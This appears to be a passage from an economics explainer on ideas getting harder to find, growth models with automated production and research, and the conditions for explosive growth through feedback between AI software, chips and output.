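| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The range of 1.2 to 1.8 for AI companies falls in the middle of the estimates in this table, but the data are consistent with values both above and below one. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of one because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year.

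The numerator is uncertain partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers estimate it as the improvement in AI models that growth in training compute doesn't explain, much as Solow estimated technical change. Like Solow's residual, this estimate can include other things, such as the effect of better or more plentiful training data. Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If companies achieved those gains by spending more on data, and the count of research effort leaves that spending out, the estimate of r is too high.

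The difference between small and large models complicates the measurement further, because the record of the past few years fits two explanations. Many recent methods may help only when there is a lot of compute, in which case some of the measured progress depended on compute growing at the same time. Or researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because their employers were building them, and could have found better methods for small models if someone had paid them to.

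### Counting research inside AI companies

Research effort at an AI company depends on at least three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI models that help with the research (inference compute). Cunningham and colleagues combine them by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%.

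Companies publish few of the numbers needed for this measurement. Total staff at the leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled each year in 2023–2025, but those totals include salespeople and lawyers. Researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing some earlier models. At OpenAI in 2024, about 90% of the compute for research and development went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. The world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year. There were no published figures for the share of spending that went to inference compute used in research, or for the growth of that compute over several years.

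The missing figure can change the result. If people make up a third of research spending and double every year, while experiments make up the rest and grow 3.3-fold, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, r is then 1.07. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If such inference had averaged 5% of research spending over those months, and the other inputs had grown as before, r would fall to about 0.77.

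An AI company in the middle of such a change isn't on a balanced growth path. Some of the new effort may not have produced results yet, in which case a low ratio would reflect the delay.

Bloom and colleagues avoid the need for separate shares by counting total spending and adjusting it for prices. This works less well for AI research because no single price index suits it. Computing gets cheaper quickly, while hiring researchers doesn't. Companies also haven't published spending figures for enough years to show a trend.

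A more informative test would randomly give some research teams more people and others more compute, then compare how much each group achieved. That would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, which asks managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from the people who make the decisions.

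### Could the estimates be wrong about ideas?

Research productivity may have fallen because research drew in less able people as it expanded, rather than because ideas got harder to find (Ekerdt and Wu 2025). If the most talented people enter research first, a tenfold rise in the number of researchers raises their total ability less than tenfold, and estimates that treat all researchers as equally able overstate β.

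Dividing spending by wages only partly corrects for this. A less able researcher who earns less counts for less, but the wage used is an average over all graduates, and the share of people with degrees rose greatly over the same decades. If the average graduate also became less able, the wage of a graduate of fixed ability must have risen faster than the average wage.

If it rose one percentage point a year faster, then research effort grew by 3.3% a year instead of 4.3%, which lowers β to about 2.5 and raises r to 0.4. For β to be zero, average ability would have had to fall by 5.1% a year for seven decades, leaving the average researcher about one-fortieth as able as in the 1930s. So falling ability could explain a good part of the decline, but hardly all of it.

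A second copy of an AI researcher is exactly as able as the first. So to the extent that declining researcher quality held back human research, historical estimates of r are too low for automated research.

Another objection, from Alston and Pardey (2022) in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, is that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year. In agriculture, where the data are unusually good, research affects productivity for a long time after it is done, and knowledge also loses value over time.

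A constant delay makes no difference to r if research effort has always grown at the same rate, because effort ten years ago was growing as fast as effort now. The objection matters most when the growth rate of research effort has recently changed. If research effort has just accelerated, its results are still to come, so research productivity looks worse than it is.

Spillovers between fields can bias estimates in either direction. Chip designers use advances in optics, chemistry and software that chip companies did not pay for. If research in those fields was growing faster than research on chips, the true r for chips is below five. But an estimate for chips alone leaves out whatever chip research contributed to other industries. Spillovers between countries raise the same problem. For farming, β is 2.2 when the count includes only American research and 3.3 when it includes research worldwide.

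Applying any of these estimates to AI requires a further assumption. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all add to a single quantity of research effort, so that estimates from past research also apply to AI. But λ, for example, could be different for AI research. A thousand copies of the same model may be more likely than a thousand people to try the same idea, or they may share results so quickly that they duplicate less. There is no long record of automated research from which to estimate the difference.

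### More products instead of harder ideas

Second-wave endogenous growth models, which extend the model of Aghion and Howitt, explain the same history by the growing number of products that a larger population develops. If M is the number of product lines, efficiency in each line grows at

g_A = θ R/M

When R and M grow at the same rate, research effort per line stays constant, and so does the growth rate. Economists call improvements within a line vertical innovation and the addition of new lines horizontal innovation. A larger population gives a one-time gain from greater variety, and a growing population adds steadily to growth. But exponential growth can continue even with a constant population, which is impossible in the semi-endogenous model.

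The two accounts fit the data for the whole economy about equally well, because in both, many more researchers produce no faster growth. The evidence on individual technologies looks more decisive, because corn breeders and chip designers needed ever more research to keep improving the same product. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a reply by Aghion and colleagues that improving any one product may get harder, but entrepreneurs can then replace it with a new product that has more room for improvement. This replacement would not show up in a study that follows corn or transistors over time.

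Both sides agree that ideas get harder to find within a product line. They disagree about whether new lines keep appearing fast enough to compensate, and no estimate of β for existing products can settle that.

Trammell finds a stranger problem in almost all the second-wave models. They assume that people can make up for having fewer kinds of goods by having enough of each. If a society halves the number of product lines but keeps all its researchers, each remaining line gets twice the research and its efficiency grows twice as fast. Halving the number of lines again doubles the growth rate again. In these models, a society could produce unlimited output in as short a time as it liked by cutting the number of lines towards zero quickly enough.

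Taken literally, this requires a continuous range of products and researchers who can switch between them instantly. But even with some friction, narrowing the range would greatly benefit society, and any country, large firm or philanthropist could have tried it. So either growth has always been extremely inefficient, or the models leave something out.

Alwyn Young's 1998 model, the earliest of the group, avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on a single product quickly become almost useless. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If efficiency in each line can't grow faster than some maximum rate, output doesn't become infinite in finite time, even when research and production are fully automated. The growth rate of output still rises exponentially, because robots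 can build more robots and get better at it as efficiency improves. If efficiency can grow by at most 2% a year, for instance, the growth rate of output would double only every 35 years.

Alternatively, growth may really have been that inefficient, though Trammell considers this much less likely. The inefficiency would arise because entrepreneurs need a new product to profit from a patent, so they keep developing slightly different products when society would gain more from improving a few. If so, automated researchers that coordinated better could produce very fast growth even if they were no more numerous or able than human researchers were a few generations ago.

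Two other explanations don't depend on the number of products. Firms in a larger economy may put more effort into protecting their profits and less into discovery, as Dinopoulos and Syropoulos proposed in 2007. Alternatively, bureaucracy and a worse research culture may have made scientists less productive, as the entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested. In either case, measured β would partly reflect how people organise research, so it would be a weaker guide to what machines could discover.

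Trammell thinks the semi-endogenous explanation accounts for most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity, and notes that many growth theorists favour the second-wave account. The choice of explanation affects some conclusions about AI more than others. Conditions for explosive growth that compare r with a threshold rely on the semi-endogenous equation, as do estimates of how far AI could improve its own software before progress slowed. If research on each product has a maximum speed, as in Young's model, passing such a threshold would lead to rising growth but not an explosion. Energy, materials and tasks that machines can't do could limit growth under either explanation, because they restrict what an economy can produce with the ideas it has.

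## What changes when AI replaces people in production and research

In the semi-endogenous model, people do the research, so research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. If machines did the research, effort could grow as fast as people could afford to build machines. Machines could also take over people's work in factories and offices.

Whether this would speed up growth depends on which inputs are accumulable. An input is accumulable if an economy that produces more ends up with more of that input. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Using this idea, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could make growth speed up dramatically. The argument has three premises:

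1. Growth keeps speeding up if the combined returns to accumulable inputs are large enough. Doubling all of these inputs must more than double output, even though ideas get harder to find.
2. Human labour is not accumulable today, because people in richer societies do not have more children.
3. AI that can do people's work would make labour accumulable, because output can pay for more chips and robots.

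Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making laptops. At first they make people more productive, but once everyone has one, another laptop adds nothing. An AI system could replace both the laptop and the person using it, so additional systems would still be useful.

### When more output meant more people

For most of history, labour was probably accumulable. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models that period with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so better technology ends up feeding more people instead of making each person richer. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

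The amount of land is fixed, so a larger population has less land per person. If land's share of income is one-third, income per person is proportional to A/p^(1/3), where p is the population. Doubling A therefore supports eight times as many people at the same income per person. A larger population invents more, which supports still more people, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. The population then grows hyperbolically, as technology does when β is below zero.

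Kremer compared the prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Over the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

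The population stopped following that curve decades before the date arrived. It grew by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when Kremer's fitted line gives 2.3%. Kremer attributes the gap to population growth rising with income in poor societies but falling with income in rich ones. Davidson dates this change, known as the demographic transition, to about 1880 in the developed countries. From then on, higher output made people richer but not more numerous, and, as the first two premises predict, growth in income per person in the leading economies stayed near 2% a year instead of speeding up.

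Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, where the last inhabitants had died out. The probability of this match by chance is 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it also underestimated the population density of the Americas in 1500, giving 0.06 people per square kilometre against an estimated 0.36.

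### How far to trust the long record

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence of a long hyperbolic trend. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the record at least as well, and most of the earlier data are extremely unreliable. Kremer took most of the figures from a historical atlas in which many are little more than guesses. The atlas's compilers often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so the figures are weak evidence about how population and the economy are related. Kremer had considered whether the compilers' theory might have shaped the numbers, but as far as he could tell, they believed in sudden inventions followed by long standstills, which would have worked against his result.

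David Roodman, who fitted a related model to world output, replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the argument only requires the growth rate to rise with output, not in proportion to it. He estimated that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has risen with the 0.55 power of output, so that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by 46%. If this pattern continued, output would still become infinite at a finite date, for which Roodman (2026) gives a median year of 2047. But as Davidson points out, the model predicts too little growth around the Industrial Revolution and too much since 1960. The first error is evidence for a one-off transition, and the second would be expected if people stopped having more children as they got richer.

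Growth might instead have stopped speeding up because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson considered this but concluded that falling birth rates mattered more. We can check this using r, the returns to research. When population responds fully to output, a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/ℓ percent more people, where ℓ is land's share of income. Research effort then grows 1/ℓ times as fast as technology, so technological growth speeds up if r is larger than ℓ.

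With r at 0.32, growth speeds up if land's share is 10%, but just fails to if it is one-third. Kremer used both figures and called the higher one generous. Land's share is small in an industrial economy, which supports Davidson's view of what happened after 1880. The modern estimate of r implies much weaker feedback between people and ideas in the farming societies of earlier millennia.

The argument that AI could raise the limit on growth does not depend entirely on this history, because increasing returns also arise when many people can use the same idea at once. But the centuries before 1880 offer the only direct test, since only then did higher output lead to a larger workforce, and the data from that period are poor.

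### Automation task by task

To add AI to the growth equations, economists divide work into tasks. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital can do what a unit of labour did before. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that if people and machines are assigned to tasks in the best way, the model reduces to the familiar Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where α is now the share of tasks that machines do.

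Automation therefore raises α, and with it the growth limit in Solow's model, g_A/(1−α). If technology improves at 1.2% a year and the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40% to 70%, long-run growth in income per person rises from 2% to 4% a year.

People have been automating work for two centuries, but for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share of income rose as this model predicts. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that new tasks for people may appear as fast as machines take over old ones. The model also assumes that each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes, which is too optimistic if tasks can't easily replace one another.

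With that assumption in place, let f_Y be the share of people's present work in production that machines take over, and f_A the same share for research. Both are zero at the start, with α at 0.4 for the machines already in use. The two equations become

Y = A K^a L^(1−a), where a = α + (1−α) f_Y

dA/dt = θ (K^f_A L^(1−f_A))^λ A^(1−β)

A fixed fraction of people and of capital works in research, and θ absorbs those fractions.

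### A one-off boost to research

Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight and then never gets any better. People still do the research, so f_A stays at zero. With λ = 1, technology grows ten times as fast at first, at almost 13% a year instead of 1.29%. As with a sudden doubling of researchers, the faster growth then fades. If the number of researchers keeps growing at 4% a year, technology is about 55% above its old path after ten years, and its growth rate has fallen to 3.3%. After 25 years it is 84% above the old path and growing at 1.9%.

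In the long run, A is 10^0.32 times as high as it would have been, or roughly double. Once capital has caught up, income per person is 3.4 times as high and growth is back at its old rate. This would be a huge change in living standards, but it is a level effect. Growth would stay higher only if the boost itself kept growing. For example, if AI made researchers another 10% more productive every year, technology growth would be 3.2 percentage points higher for as long as that continued.

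AI might also lead firms to do less research. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which every innovation requires one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If AI makes the machine step almost instant, each new product loses its market to the next one so quickly that human research is no longer profitable, and growth tapers off. A government could prevent this by funding the research.

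### Machines that do all the production

Now suppose machines take over all the work in production, while people still do all the research. The exponent on capital rises to one and labour drops out of the equation:

Y = A K

Twice as many machines now produce twice as much, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. If technology is fixed, output grows for ever at the constant rate sA − δ.

In the worked example of the Solow model, each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year, people save 20% of income, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If the new machines are no more productive than that, output grows at 3% a year. The old economy also grew at 3%, but only with constant technological progress. Saving 40% would permanently raise growth to 11%, the kind of effect Solow had found implausible in the Harrod–Domar model. A single invention that raises A by 10% now also adds 0.8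 percentage points to growth in every later year.

Growth could be much faster if machines that replace workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that hardware able to do as much computation as a human brain costs about $15,000. If that much hardware could replace an average American worker, output would grow by more than 30% a year with a saving rate of 20%, even without better technology. But at $150,000 per worker, people would have to save their entire income to reach 30%. The calculation neglects depreciation, which is a serious omission if chips need replacing every few years.

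When technology improves as well, the growth rate of output is

g_Y = g_A + sA − δ

which rises as A rises. With the numbers from the worked example and technology improving at 1.2% a year, output grows by 4.2% at first, by 12.2% after 58 years, when A has doubled, and by 28.2% after another 58. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

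But human researchers would probably not keep technology improving at 1.2% a year. With the population growing at 1% a year, the long-run rate is 0.32%, so A takes more than 200 years to double. Growth would still speed up, but so slowly that people might not notice it within a lifetime.

### Machines that do all the research

Suppose instead that machines do all the research, while production needs people as much as it does today. Research effort then grows as fast as capital, which on a balanced path grows as fast as output. So g_A = r g_Y, and putting this into the production function gives

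g_Y − n = r n/(1 − α − r)

With human researchers, long-run growth in income per person was r n/(1−α), or 0.53 times population growth. It is now 1.14 times population growth.

The increase comes from a feedback loop. If output rises by 1%, the economy can afford 1% more research machines, which eventually make technology 0.32% better. Once capital has adjusted, this raises output by another 0.53%. That pays for more research machines, which raise output by a further 0.28%, then 0.15%. Each round is about half as large as the one before, so the gains beyond the initial 1% add up to 1.14%.

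Automating research alone raises the growth limit but does not remove it. With the population growing at 1% a year, the new limit is 1.1%, still below America's historical rate of 2%. If the population is constant, growth eventually fades to zero, as it does with human researchers. Automation could still bring a large one-off gain before growth settles at its limit, since machines might do far more research than people do now.

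If r were above 0.6, each round of the feedback would be larger than the last, and growth would become explosive. In a simpler model without capital in production, Aghion and colleagues find explosive growth only if r is above one. The threshold is lower here because investment in ordinary capital amplifies every improvement in technology.

### Machines in both

If machines do some of the work in production and some in research, more capital raises output in two ways. An extra 1% of capital directly raises output by α + (1−α) f_Y percent. It also raises research effort by f_A percent, and so, in the long run, technology and output by r f_A percent. Growth is explosive if these add up to more than 1%, because people then invest part of the larger output and capital rises by more than it did the time before. Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by 1−α gives the condition

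f_Y + f_A r/(1−α) > 1

With α = 0.4 and r = 0.32, the second term is 0.53 f_A. Fully automating research alone gives 0.53, which is below the threshold of one. Fully automating production alone gives exactly one, the borderline case in which growth rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Fully automating both gives 1.53, so output reaches infinity at a finite date.

*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) proves that the condition is correct. The 2017 paper had the right threshold, but its proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones suspected there was a neater proof and asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for one in December 2025. The 2026 note presents ChatGPT's answer.

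In the proof, technology that is 1% better eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1−a) percent, and 1% more capital eventually raises technology by r f_A percent. Growth is explosive if the product of these two effects, r f_A/(1−a), is greater than one. Since 1−a equals (1−α)(1−f_Y), this is the same as the condition above.

To show that output really becomes infinite, the proof replaces K by K^(1−a) and A by A^β. This removes each variable's diminishing returns from its own equation. The two equations then combine into one in which a variable grows at least as fast as a power of itself, and that power is above one exactly when the product of the two effects is. Depreciation can't prevent the explosion, because it only grows in proportion to capital. (The substitution fails when production is fully automated, since 1−a is then zero, but in that case any lasting share of automated research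 is enough.)

The table gives the share of people's production work that machines would have to take over for growth to become explosive.

| Returns to research (r) | If machines do half of research | If machines do all of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | more than 73% | more than 47% |
| 0.4 | more than 67% | more than 33% |
| 0.6 | more than 50% | any share above zero |
| 1.0 | more than 17% | none needed |

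Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same threshold for fully automated research in a different way. They find that growth is explosive if a, the exponent on accumulable inputs in production, is above 0.68. It equals 0.68 when f_Y is 47%.

At r = 0.32, growth is therefore explosive if machines take over about two-thirds of people's work in each sector, rather than all of it. This assumes that tasks keep fixed shares of spending, and it depends on the estimate of r. Aghion and colleagues illustrate their condition with an example in which machines do half the tasks in both sectors and β is only 0.5, which puts the economy well above the threshold for explosive growth. With a β of 3.1, the value Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, the same economy is far below the threshold.

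The value of r might also be different for machines. Research may have become harder partly because people need ever longer to learn what is already known. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might avoid that problem, which would raise r. But if the easiest discoveries have already been made, AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

The condition determines where the equations eventually lead, but growth can take decades to take off. Suppose machines take over all work in both sectors, technology starts out improving at 1.29% a year, λ is 1, and each unit of capital initially yields 0.4 units of output a year. With saving and depreciation as before, output grows by about 4% a year at first, passes 30% after some 63 years, and becomes infinite after almost 80. The timing depends mostly on how much the machines cost. If each unit of capital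 yields one unit of output a year instead, growth passes 30% after about 14 years and output becomes infinite after 30.

Some critics reject the models because they predict infinite output. Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within some range, and that a model can be a good guide until physical limits take over. That seems right, but it also means we can't use the equations to predict how high growth would rise before something stopped it. The models also treat technology as a single quantity, although software and chips improve at very different rates.

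### Self-improvement and explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

Aghion and colleagues write this idea as an equation for an AI that works on improving itself:

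dA/dt = A^(1+ω)

where A is now the AI's ability. Good's argument gives a reason to think that ability keeps rising. Whether it explodes depends on ω, which combines two opposing effects: a more able AI does more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find.

For example, suppose the AI takes a year to double its ability the first time. If ω is 0.5, ability becomes infinite after 3.4 years. If ω is zero, ability doubles every year and is about a thousand times its starting level after ten years. If ω is −0.5, ability has grown 26-fold by then, and its growth rate keeps falling. The AI improves itself in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion in the mathematical sense.

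So Good's conclusion requires both self-improvement and improvements that get easier to make as ability rises, once the AI's greater ability is taken into account. If an AI that is twice as able does twice as much research, ω equals λ − β, which is positive only if r is above one. The estimate of r for the American economy is far below one, while those for software lie on both sides of one.

Good may have meant only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. This could happen without an explosion, since even the slowing process in the example multiplies ability 26-fold in a decade. Whether it would happen depends on how much room for improvement there is and how fast the process starts.

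Explosive growth also doesn't require self-improvement in Good's sense. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates as the number of people rises, even though they never become more intelligent. Likewise, output could explode with machines that are never better than people at any task, as long as the economy can keep building more of them and they do enough of the work in production and research.

Even an AI with unlimited intelligence would not necessarily make output explode. Aghion and colleagues separate thinking tasks from physical ones, such as building and transporting things. Unlimited intelligence directly affects only the thinking tasks. When production needs both kinds, output explodes only if the AI also finds ways to keep raising productivity in physical work, where natural laws may set a firm limit.

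## Feedback between software, chips and output

The conditions for explosive growth in the previous section treat technology as a single quantity. But the amount of work AI can do depends on the quality of its software and the quality and number of its chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include these separately in a growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With their estimates, growth becomes explosive once AI does a little over 13% of people's present work in every sector, compared with about two-thirds in the model with a single technology.

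### Two kinds of loop

A technological loop connects different fields of research. Better software lets the same chips do more work, and part of that work can be designing better chips. Those chips then run more AI, which can improve the software again. Such loops are older than AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips running better chip-design tools. Until recently, though, people did most of the designing, and better chips did not increase the number of chip designers.

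AI that does useful work raises output, and people can spend part of the increase on more chips, which run more AI. This economic loop needs no research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that extra output can pay for the computing power to train more capable AI even if nobody finds a better algorithm. The loop already operates inside individual companies, which buy more chips as their revenue grows. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop through the whole economy to be slower.

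Chips are part of both kinds of loop. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate chip technology, which is research and design, from chip production, which also needs people or robots to build factories. They think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where twice as many robots could build at least twice as much. These rough judgements leave out regulation and other ways people might slow the process.

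### How two fields can keep each other going

Let S be the level of software and H the level of chip technology, and suppose that each field's progress depends on both:

g_S = θ_S S^(−0.5) H^(0.3)

g_H = θ_H H^(−0.5) S^(1.2)

The exponents of −0.5 mean ideas get harder to find in both fields. If either software or chips stopped improving, progress in the other would fade. The positive exponents represent spillovers, the help each field gets from the other.

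If chips become 1% better, software eventually rises 0.6% above the path it would otherwise have followed (0.3/0.5). If software becomes 1% better, chips eventually rise 2.4% above theirs (1.2/0.5). A 1% improvement in chips therefore leads to a further improvement in chips of 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44%, which leads to a still larger one, and growth is explosive. This happens even though software responds weakly to better chips, because chips respond strongly to better software. If the spillover from software to chips were 0.6 instead of 1.2, each improvement in chips would lead to another only 0.72 times as large, and growth would fade.

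An economy has more than two stocks that feed one another, and the number of possible loops grows quickly with the number of stocks. Davidson and colleagues therefore use a test that covers all the loops at once. It starts from a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each stock. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly gain in the row's stock rises when the column's stock is 1% larger.

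For such a table, there is one set of proportions in which the stocks can rise and have their yearly gains rise in the same proportions. In the example, the percentage rise in chips has to be twice that in software. If software rises by 1% and chips by 2%, the yearly gain in software rises by 1.1% (0.5 + 2 × 0.3) and the yearly gain in chips by 2.2% (1.2 + 2 × 0.5). Both percentages are 1.1 times the rise in the corresponding stock. Mathematicians call this multiple the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. When it is above one, yearly gains rise by a larger percentage than the stocks, so growth rates keep rising. At exactly one, growth is steady, and below one it fades.

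### The condition for the whole economy

The model has four sectors: production, software research, chip research and all other research. Let f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A be the shares of people's present work in them that AI takes over, and let r_S, r_H and r_A be the returns to research in the three research sectors. The eigenvalue test then reduces to a sum. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

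The terms come from asking what happens when AI labour, the total amount of work AI can do, rises by 1%. AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and the stock of chips, so a 1% gain in any of the three raises it by 1%.

- In software research, the effort rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S r_S percent better.
- In chip research, chips become f_H r_H percent better in the same way.
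- In other research, general technology becomes f_A r_A percent better. Once capital has adjusted, this raises output, and with it the stock of chips that people can afford, by f_A r_A/(1−α) percent.
- In production, output rises by (1−α) f_Y percent at first and by f_Y percent once capital has adjusted, and the stock of chips rises with it.

If these gains add up to more than 1%, each round raises AI labour by more than the previous one did. Better software and chips add to AI labour without passing through output, so the formula does not divide r_S and r_H by 1−α. If AI does no software or chip research, the condition is the same as in the model with a single technology.

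Davidson and colleagues set r_S at 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share of income, 1−α, at 0.6. If AI takes over the same share f of the work in every sector, the sum is (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) f, or 7.53 f, which passes one when f reaches about 13%. The table also shows what happens if chip research has lower returns.

| Where AI takes over work | Share needed if r_H = 5 | If r_H = 3 | If r_H = 2 |
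|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Production and other research only | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Most of the difference from the earlier threshold of two-thirds comes from chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.53. In *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”* (2025), a critique of an earlier version of the paper, Paul Luk of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority pointed out that an r_H of 2 would raise the threshold for equal automation from 13% to about 22%. He also asked how stable the returns to research would be in future.

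In the equation, automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a factor of about ten. That is closer to the ratio between chip research and other research, which is 5/0.53, or about 9.4.

AI raises the growth limit even when it does too little work for an explosion. If the population grows at a rate n, the same equations give long-run growth in total output of

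g_Y = 1.53 n (1−f)/(1 − 7.53 f)

With population growth of 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year without AI, by 5.6% if AI does 10% of the work, and by 14% if it does 12%. According to the paper's summary, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. Growth rises so steeply near the threshold that small errors in f or r_H change the forecast greatly. At 12% automation, for example, lowering r_H from 5 to 4 reduces long-run growth from 14% to 6.2%.

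### From a threshold to a date

To estimate how soon an explosion could come, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model with numbers based on recent trends in AI. If AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, output becomes infinite after about six years. If AI instead takes over 15% of the work in every sector, this happens after about 16 years, and at 20% it happens after about nine.

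The six-year case is the fastest, although its loops aren't the strongest. Its sum is 1.33, compared with 1.51 when AI does 20% of the work everywhere. The date also depends on how fast each stock grows at the start, and software improves much faster than general technology. A loop that runs mostly through software can therefore reach very high growth sooner than a stronger loop that relies on the rest of the economy.

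But the fast case depends heavily on the value of r_S. At r_S = 1, full automation of software research brings the sum to one, and 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, most of it from chip research. If r_S were 0.8 and r_H were 2, the sum would be 0.98 and there would be no explosion. Some existing estimates of r_S are above one and others are below, so this outcome is well within the uncertainty.

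The simulated economy also starts on a balanced growth path, with implausibly high investment rates. The real AI industry is far from balanced growth, since the stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year while output grows by a few percent. Spending on chips can grow faster than output for some time, but not once it is a large share of output. More realistic investment rates would delay the explosion, perhaps by a lot, but they would leave the thresholds unchanged because the condition doesn't include a saving rate.

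Another problem is that the model has no time lags, so a gain in one sector immediately starts to help the others. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates delays of days to months for software, many months for getting new chip technology into factories and making a stock of chips, and years for building new factories. Only a few rounds of factory building would fit into six years.

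The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes a more general objection to models of this kind in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He proves that if gains arrive in separate rounds, ability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so ability stays finite however much each round adds. Some loops in chip technology are very long. For example, Ord says it could take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

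Ord describes an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years as at the start, and their speed then quadruples every year.

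If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth could still speed up enormously, but it would settle at a higher limit instead of exploding. Ord considers this pattern quite plausible, at least until ability approaches some upper limit. The objection is therefore stronger against the exact date of a singularity than against the claim that growth would accelerate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out the chip loop for a similar reason. Its model holds the number of chips fixed, on the view that chips are unlikely to join the loop on the short timescales that worry people most. If chip research is too slow to matter within six years, the sum in the fast simulation falls from 1.33 to 1.08. If the loops through output are also too slow, the sum falls to exactly 1.

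All these calculations assume that tasks keep fixed shares of spending, so the work left to people never becomes a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth still occurs despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In their model, this condition is harder to meet when there is an input that people cannot increase. Luk adds that the model has no demand side, and asks whether machines can provide everything people want, such as company and care.

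### Returns measured on human research

Most estimates of r_S come from software other than today's leading AI models. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's note lists values from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem solvers. Without help from any other sector, automating 29% of software research would be enough for an explosion if r_S were 3.5, but even full automation would not be enough if it were 0.8.

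The r_H of 5 comes from decades in which people did most of the research, and it covers all of chip companies' research spending, including equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower it to 3 to isolate the contribution of human thinking, which they assume is 60% of the total. They then double it because better chips can be used to train more capable AI as well as to run more of it, and reduce the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They would lower it further in deference to experts who think the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits, but they still expect it to be well above one.

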